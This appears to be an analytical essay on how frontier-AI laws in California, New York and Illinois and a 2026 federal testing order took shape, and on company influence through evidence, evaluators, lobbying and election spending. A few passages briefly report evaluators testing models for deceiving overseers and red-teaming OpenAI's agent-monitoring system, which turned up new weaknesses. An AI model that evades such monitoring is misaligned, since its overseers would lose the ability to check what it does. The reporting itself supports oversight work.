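The committee's July version added a revenue test of $100 million a year to avoid burdening startups and delayed audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business. The final law raised the revenue test to $500 million and dropped the audits, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It is less clear who asked for the increase. Unlike a spending test, a revenue test allows a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing to train a frontier model and avoid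 the heavier duties.

The July version would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead sends the legislature advice once a year. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, had warned in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that updating mechanisms would probably be left out because they lacked champions.

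### How New York and Illinois used California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, the same two thresholds as SB 1047. Two matching thresholds are less likely to be a coincidence than one matching round number, so New York's drafters probably borrowed them from the vetoed bill.

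Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* found that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. A $500 million revenue test replaced the tests based on compute spending. Maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, while California allows 15 days. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had also set a 72-hour deadline.

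Another law-firm article, Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, says California's law provided the framework for New York's. That is true of the amended act, but the original passed before California's law existed.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to NBC News figures repeated by Anintent. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled in significant part on the other two. Illinois also required the annual independent audits that California had dropped.

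| Measure | What it covers | Independent audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, final version, 2024 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> that cost over $100 million in compute | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, committee version, July 2025 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> with $100 million in revenue | Yearly from 2030 | Amended |
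| SB 53, final version, September 2025 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup>, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Largely as in SB 53 | None | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, July 2026 | Largely as in SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |

States often copy one another's laws because drafting is hard and another state's law has already passed despite opposition. But similar laws can also come from advocates who take the same proposal to several capitals. Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* lists "Secure AI", apparently the same group, among those whose concerns the Illinois amendments addressed. Companies also had a reason to want matching laws, since one set of documents can then satisfy several states.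 These explanations are compatible, and the texts alone can't show how much each contributed. Spending on both sides and the threat of federal preemption also influenced the negotiations.

### How company safety policies became a legal duty

In September 2023 METR, the evaluator then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". A company would name the dangerous abilities it was testing for and say in advance what protections it would need if a model had them. If the protections weren't ready, it would pause. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier with advice from METR, so the evaluator and the company developed the idea together. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks.

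Researchers were already considering how to make such practices compulsory. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended risk assessments and outside scrutiny in their July 2023 paper, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discussed how regulators could turn safety practices into legal requirements. In June 2024, the California committee defended SB 1047 by arguing that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers "already claim to implement".

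The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed SB 1047, even though its rules matched companies' existing practice. The bill would have let the state sue over an inadequate safeguard and would have forbidden some releases, whereas a voluntary policy leaves both decisions to the company. Similarity to existing practice helps a proposal, but companies seem to care at least as much about who decides whether they have done enough.

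SB 53 mostly lets large developers decide what their safety plans require. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break its commitments unnoticed, but still allows it to weaken them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed SB 53, as it had opposed SB 1047.

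The Illinois audits add an outside check on whether companies keep their promises. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and that companies must publish a redacted report. The auditors assess the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act. A company that promised little in its framework and kept those promises could pass that part of the audit.

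OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, while trade groups criticised it, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's support fits the idea that companies prefer laws that codify what they already do, because its own policy had promised a roughly annual outside review of its procedures since October 2024. Amendments addressing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information. Those who propose testing can also stand to gain from it, because an audit requirement creates demand for people who know how to evaluate AI models, and many of them work for the organisations that recommended such checks.

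The revenue test in these laws puts the main costs on the largest developers and exempts most startups, so the laws don't fit the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which big companies use regulation to keep small competitors out. A large company might still prefer a mild law to a strict one, or three similar laws to three different ones, and the final texts are consistent with those preferences.

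### The federal testing framework of 2026

In Washington, the executive branch acted before Congress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. By May, officials had drafted an executive order giving the government up to 90 days of access to such models before their release. Trump rejected that draft. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the version he signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

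The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Directly measuring a dangerous ability avoids the main weakness of counting operations. But a developer can't run the test until it has a model, and outsiders can't check a secret standard. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, guessed without offering evidence that officials were keeping the process classified to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

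Kingdon's framework fits this case better than it fits the threshold. A federal centre had already been testing models before release under voluntary agreements that began under Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so a solution already existed. Then Mythos turned a possible danger into an immediate problem for officials who had promised to leave the industry alone.

Officially, companies join the new programme voluntarily, and the order states that it does not require licences. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, because the order cites no statute that would let the administration require them. Biden, by contrast, invoked the Defense Production Act as the authority for his reporting rules.

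Ten days later the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable. It lifted the restrictions on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. By 8 July the administration had reportedly approved a wider release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now effectively need permission to release their best models. The Center is a critic of the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government's request to OpenAI is documented, but OpenAI's motive for agreeing is inferred. It plausibly agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and it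 may also have shared the government's security concerns.

California, New York and Illinois had all stopped short of the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in a 2023 paper, but if the critics are right, something close to it now exists. It came about through a surprising model and an existing power to control exports, and there is little sign that the paper contributed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Congress could still require testing by law.

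Officials reportedly finished the detailed federal framework in early August but did not publish it. Unless Congress obtains it or somebody leaks it, nobody outside the government and the companies can trace its wording to earlier documents, as anyone can with the sentence that SB 1047's drafters copied from Biden's order.

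## How companies shape the evidence and expertise that policymakers use

An official deciding which AI models are dangerous needs to know what the models can do, how reliable the tests are and how the developer responded to the results. The companies that would be regulated know most of this. Information capture is the influence an industry gains over its regulators by flooding them with technical information or by controlling what they find out. Flooding is easier to study because it leaves documents that researchers can count.

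### What 17 policy experts said about company influence

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a list of ways companies might influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most.

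| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose America a race with China |
| Advocacy, including paid lobbying | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Keeping the contents of training data secret |
| Status | 7 | Treating only people who build AI as experts |
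| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund friendly candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Many company comments on a federal risk framework |

Nine experts worried that companies withhold information, and only one worried that they supply too much. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better data than anybody else, and compared arguing with them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

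Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, Stigler's classic version of capture, and two of them doubted that it applied. One pointed out that billion-dollar training runs already keep small rivals out.

These numbers show how many people thought a channel was important, not how much influence passed through it. Showing people a list also suggests answers. Wei and colleagues found some of their experts through people they knew, so several may have formed their opinions from the same conversations and *Politico* articles. Still, interviews suit a subject where most of the evidence is private, and the experts had little reason to play down the flooding of regulators if they had seen it.

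The questions covered only companies. Experts asked about philanthropies might well have named several of the same channels, since foundations also fund university research, journalism and congressional staff. The paper lists the AI safety community as another interest that can influence policy, and Wei was a fellow at RAND, which has received money from Open Philanthropy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for capture in the news instead. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched articles about large international AI events for 27 patterns known from industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil. They recorded 249 instances, many of which concerned how companies framed the debate. But journalists mostly report what companies do in public, and a company may tell a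 summit that regulation stifles innovation without persuading anyone. A count of instances therefore doesn't establish capture under the stricter definition used by Wei and colleagues, in which industry influence has to cause a policy that harms the public interest.

### When safety testing becomes an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety research itself to influence the law. Both work at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, so this criticism comes from close to the field. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished technology that helps people avoid a law, such as file-sharing programs, from efforts to change the law, of which lobbying was his main example. Yew and Judge think safety techniques can serve the same purpose as lobbying.

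Yew and Judge's strongest example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies describe their tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which makes binding rules look premature. They then fund research to improve the science, which makes their tests look more rigorous and strengthens the case for keeping the promises voluntary. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. The two descriptions of testing can both be true, because a test may be good enough to warn a company about its own model but not good enough to justify a fine.

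Their opening example is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". That sentence fits the argument well when read alone, but in the same letter Amodei was leaning towards a binding law rather than a voluntary standard. He wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, and one benefit he named was that it would push companies to invest in this science.

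In July, Anthropic had asked for amendments to SB 1047 that would leave developers more freedom to design their own safety plans, and legislators adopted some of them. The company used the state of the science to argue about how detailed the law should be. OpenAI had also called the science nascent, in 2023, and it opposed the bill. The two companies agreed about the science but reached different conclusions about the bill, so their commercial and political judgements must have mattered too. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes large parts of the industry fighting SB 1047 "with all their might", although the federal government had by then built its testing programme around the companies' expertise.

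The later law, SB 53, also partly supports the argument. It is binding, which Yew and Judge would not have predicted, but it lets each company write the safety plan it must then follow.

Some people who don't work for AI companies also defend voluntary standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose oversight by government-licensed private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He reached this view independently, so a legislature could adopt his plan without having been misled by company claims.

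Writers who agree that officials depend on companies' expertise propose different remedies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that this dependence lets large companies influence the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislatures should pass fewer laws about particular technologies and leave more to the courts. Yew and Judge want officials to pay more attention to business incentives when judging technical claims. An advantage of Dickinson's remedy is that courts can order companies to hand over documents. However, courts usually act only after somebody has been harmed, so the remedy does little to address concerns about extinction.

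### Who supplies the most evidence to federal agencies

If companies were sending regulators large amounts of technical material, it should appear in the comments that US agencies collect before they make rules. Tran and colleagues, whose findings on preprints and self-citation were discussed earlier in relation to think tanks, built their collection to test whether it does.

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI terms and found 208 results. They kept 40 dockets (the files for a proposed rule or a request for information) that were mainly about AI and had led to some government response. These dockets received 13,698 comments. They removed 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and then removed mass mailings and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

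The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. It returned each source with the sentence that cited it. The researchers checked the results against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale that accounts for both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules where possible and another language model or their own judgement for the rest.

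Longer comments contain more citations, so the comparison has to allow for length. In simplified form, the statistical model was:

log(expected citations) = *a* + *b* × (type of commenter) + 1.26 × log(number of words) + (organisation) + (docket)

The last two terms account for organisations that cite a lot wherever they comment and for dockets that call for more references. The 1.26 implies that a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. The table gives the model's estimates for a comment of typical length. Its last two columns compare each group with businesses, so a value of 2 would mean twice as many citations.

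| Commenter | Expected citations | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.13 (may be chance) | 3.33 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.57 | 2.84 (may be chance) |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.16 | 1.19 (may be chance) |

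In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Businesses also relied heavily on websites and cited only about a sixth as many research articles. Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that government, university and civil society commenters supplied significantly more research and legal sources than businesses. This is right for research sources, but only civil society organisations and trade associations clearly exceeded businesses in legal sources.

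These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations. They are consistent with Wei's interviews, in which only one expert mentioned overload. Tran and colleagues add that companies calling for "evidence-based" policy supply less evidence than most other organisations, and they suspect that the slogan is partly a way to delay regulation. Their data can't show motives, though, and a company that sends a hastily written letter may still sincerely want better evidence.

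Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes how its own model behaved in testing may cite nothing and still tell officials something they could not learn elsewhere. A company's technical report may count as a website if it was published on the company's own site. Because the model holds length constant, it estimates how many references a page contains, but not which group sent the most pages. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but these came from all kinds of firms, so the group's average is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google sent.

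Trade associations, which represent companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the companies themselves did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their own experience while their associations make the legal case. Counting both as industry would narrow the gap between industry and everyone else.

Tran and colleagues did not find that businesses cite themselves more than others do, although research on food regulation had led the team to expect it. Universities cited their own research most often. Of the 38 organisations responsible for most self-citation, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

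Public comments do not show what companies tell officials in private. A company that can explain its position to an official over dinner has less need to write a well-referenced public letter, so a low citation count could mean either that companies have no information advantage or that they use it elsewhere. Rival experts can read and answer claims in a public docket, but they don't hear those made in a private meeting. Researchers could learn more by comparing what companies gave agencies in private with what they filed publicly. Tran and colleagues obtained 146 unpublished comments under the Freedom of Information Act. The same law covers some private correspondence with agencies, but it exempts trade secrets and does not apply to Congress.

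### Company money in academic AI research

Professors whom officials consult to check a company's claims may themselves have company funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which began paying for academic research in the 1950s as evidence linked smoking to cancer. It argues that both industries funded universities to look responsible, to influence what universities and individual scientists did, and to find sympathetic academics. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty who disclosed their funding had received some from large technology companies.

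AI companies may use methods similar to the tobacco industry's, but the evidence about their motives is much weaker. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents showing that they meant to create doubt about a danger they knew of. No comparable documents have come out of the AI companies, several of which warn about the dangers of their own products. Technology companies also have an ordinary reason to fund computer science, since they use the results and hire the students.

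Newer studies show that the ties have grown. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla and six colleagues examined about 78,000 papers on natural-language processing, the field that produced chatbots. They found that industry's presence among the authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, and that a few companies accounted for most of the industry papers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had an industry author, up from 22% in 2000. The data in both studies end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so today's shares may well be higher.

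Many academics also need access to company models or computers, because universities can't afford to train the largest systems. One of Wei's interviewees, who leads a think tank, thought this dependence led to research that is useful to the companies that own the computers. Another, who studies AI ethics, once asked a small group at an academic conference how many had ever had ties to DeepMind. A large share had, though everyone in the group was very critical of corporate influence.

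Companies also pay for research on how to test their models. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to an AI Safety Fund that makes grants to independent researchers, and Meta has funded university work on new tests. As the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, a company can support people whose sincere views already suit it. It can therefore benefit from such grants without changing anyone's opinion. The researchers it funds then publish more and train more students than colleagues without the money. The same applies to Coefficient Giving, which spends far more on AI safety research than a typical university department could.

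None of these figures shows that funding changes results, but there is good evidence that it did for tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75. Nobody seems to have published an equally clear comparison for AI. Such a comparison would need many studies of one question, such as how much a model helps an amateur make a weapon, by researchers with company money, with philanthropic money and with neither.

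### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can reduce a company's information advantage by examining its models and practices directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4 for abilities such as hacking and deceiving overseers. In 2026 evaluators also began to examine companies' internal practices, but the companies kept some control over what the evaluators could publish.

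In February and March 2026, the non-profit METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so.

METR gained deeper access to Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company had recently signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

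Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition because it takes no money from AI companies. Operational independence is harder for evaluators who work in the company's offices on its laptops. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has a commercial partnership with the company.

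METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, on which the *AI 2027* team based its November revision, depended on evidence from inside the company. Under the terms given at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

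Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to a competitor, and anyone who fears a race has a reason to keep it secret. But the same material is commercially valuable to Anthropic, so the public can't tell which reason mattered more. METR reported little important redaction in the spring but a great deal in the autumn, when it had much deeper access, possibly because companies are least willing to release the most informative evidence.

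Redaction did not prevent METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate in a private version of the same document was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement therefore matched its best guess but omitted its uncertainty. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In October METR also published a review of what Anthropic had written about misalignment. Based on examples withheld from the public, the evaluators thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

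A legislator who read only Anthropic's public reports would have missed both points. METR's reviews mention them, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning or repeat an assessment whose main evidence is secret. Hugging Face is discussing becoming an evaluator for Anthropic, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI works on similar terms. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks that year trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR published the results, which included several new weaknesses, in October. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and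 ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if a legislature votes before the findings come out.

Government evaluators don't necessarily publish more. Yew and Judge cite reporting that, for security and intellectual property reasons, Britain's AI Security Institute often keeps its test results private and doesn't say whether companies acted on them.

METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company needlessly. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. Once the Illinois audits begin, the largest developers won't be able to refuse them, but the public will see only a redacted report.

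## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies and safety advocates

A company that dislikes a bill requiring audits can pay lobbyists to change it, or pay for advertisements to defeat the bill's author at the next election. Safety advocates can also pay for lobbying and election advertisements. Both sides spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2026 midterms, but many reports of this spending mix up money promised, money given and money spent.

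### What each legal channel may buy

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company reports each quarter what it spent on lobbying, which subjects its lobbyists worked on, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. It doesn't have to name the legislators or say which side of a bill it took. The economist Alan Deardorff and the political scientist Richard Hall argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research that their small staffs have no time for. If so, lobbying affects how hard legislators work on an issue more than their position on it.

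Super PACs date from two court rulings in 2010. They may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertisements for or against a candidate, as long as they don't coordinate with any candidate, and they must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A non-profit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby freely and also spend on elections if politics isn't its main activity. It doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so when it gives to a super PAC, voters see the non-profit's name but not its donors' names, which is why critics call this "dark money".

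Election spending might gain access to legislators, elect allies or deter people from taking a position. The evidence is strongest for access. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had all donated to campaigns. It told some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices met the visitors three to four times as often as senior officials in the other offices.

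Money seems less able to elect people. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that its average effect on how people vote in general elections was about zero. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. Spending may still deter legislators without changing election results, as long as they believe an attack would unseat them. This deterrence is hard to detect because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to sponsor.

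### Lobbying totals up to the third quarter of 2026

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). By contrast, the totals that companies report cover every subject they lobby on, including child safety and privacy in Meta's case. The newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists 2025 totals of $17.9 million for Amazon, $13.1 million for Alphabet, $9.4 million for Microsoft and $4.9 million for Nvidia, which was seven times Nvidia's 2024 spending.

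The table shows spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars. The figures come from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight, another advocacy group, republished the first-quarter figures.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3 |
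| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company but barely more than the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Spending by the AI developers has grown much faster. Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 and OpenAI's for-profit company spent $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and both roughly doubled their spending within a year.

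The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. The two watchdogs evidently count differently, so comparing Issue One's second-quarter total with the Project On Government Oversight's third-quarter total would show a 70% increase that neither group reported.

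A company's lobbying total doesn't show which policies it wanted. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met members of the House and Senate and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of the growth in AI industry lobbying therefore came from a company that was asking for certain rules.

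### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the network aimed to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections.

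| Group | Backers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | More than $140 million raised by April 2026, by its own account |
| Meta's super PACs for state elections | Meta | $65 million set aside for 2026 |
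| Innovation Council Action | Tied to two of President Trump's advisers | At least $100 million promised in March 2026 |
| Public First Action, with one super PAC for each party and one for both | Anthropic, $40 million; other donors | $80 million raised by June 2026, by its own account |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | $11.7 million raised by October 2026 |

Large pledges did not always lead to spending on candidates. Leading the Future had reported raising $50.1 million in 2025, but Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) noted that it was already announcing a total of more than $125 million. ABC News (2026) reported Innovation Council Action's $100 million as a plan, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated three days after the election, does not list the group among the main spenders.

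Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it could have kept the gifts private, but Anthropic disclosed them. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. The condition has less effect than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for staff and issue advertising and ask other donors to fund its election campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

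*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but withdrew it, partly because OpenAI's employees revolted. That was nearly as much as the industry's super PACs spent on federal candidates in total. Its withdrawal probably didn't decide any race, because Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

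### Reconciling $180 million with $48 million

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark-money groups for the midterms. Two weeks later, Axios reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races. Because the first figure counts contributions to groups rather than spending on races, the two figures don't show that industry outspent the safety side almost four to one.

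The $180 million is what donors gave, while the $48 million is what reached the campaigns. Campaign Legal Center also sorted donors by the source of their wealth, so it counted Anthropic as industry even though Anthropic gave to a group that wants stricter rules. If the $180 million includes all $40 million from Anthropic, donors on the other side gave about $140 million. A donation from an Anthropic executive to a safety super PAC, for example, could be in both totals.

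A fairer comparison counts only what super PACs reported spending for or against federal candidates. By 6 November, the industry side had reported $27.9 million and safety groups and their allies $44.4 million, according to figures Gage takes from a tracker run by *Transformer*. Coefficient Giving funds *Transformer*, but the spending reports behind the tracker are public. The safety side thus raised less but spent more on federal candidates. These figures exclude Meta's money for state elections and any advertising about AI that did not mention a candidate.

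Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety group, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The article quoting him was about lobbying, but his remark also covered political donations. His claim is closer to the truth for lobbying, but it was wrong about federal elections by then.

The balance also changed during the year. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related spending on congressional races in the Texas primaries through mid-March. Curi's donors said they gave because of early spending like this. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective-altruism community, wanted to prevent a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had silenced candidates.

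### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of this went on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in a safe Manhattan seat. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

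The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost even though his side spent more, but the group did not gain an ally in Congress. It can tell state legislators considering AI bills that the author of an AI law lost after it attacked him. Those legislators could also draw a different lesson, because Lasher's position suggests that voters didn't reject AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described that week's pro-regulation candidates as "far from silenced". Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

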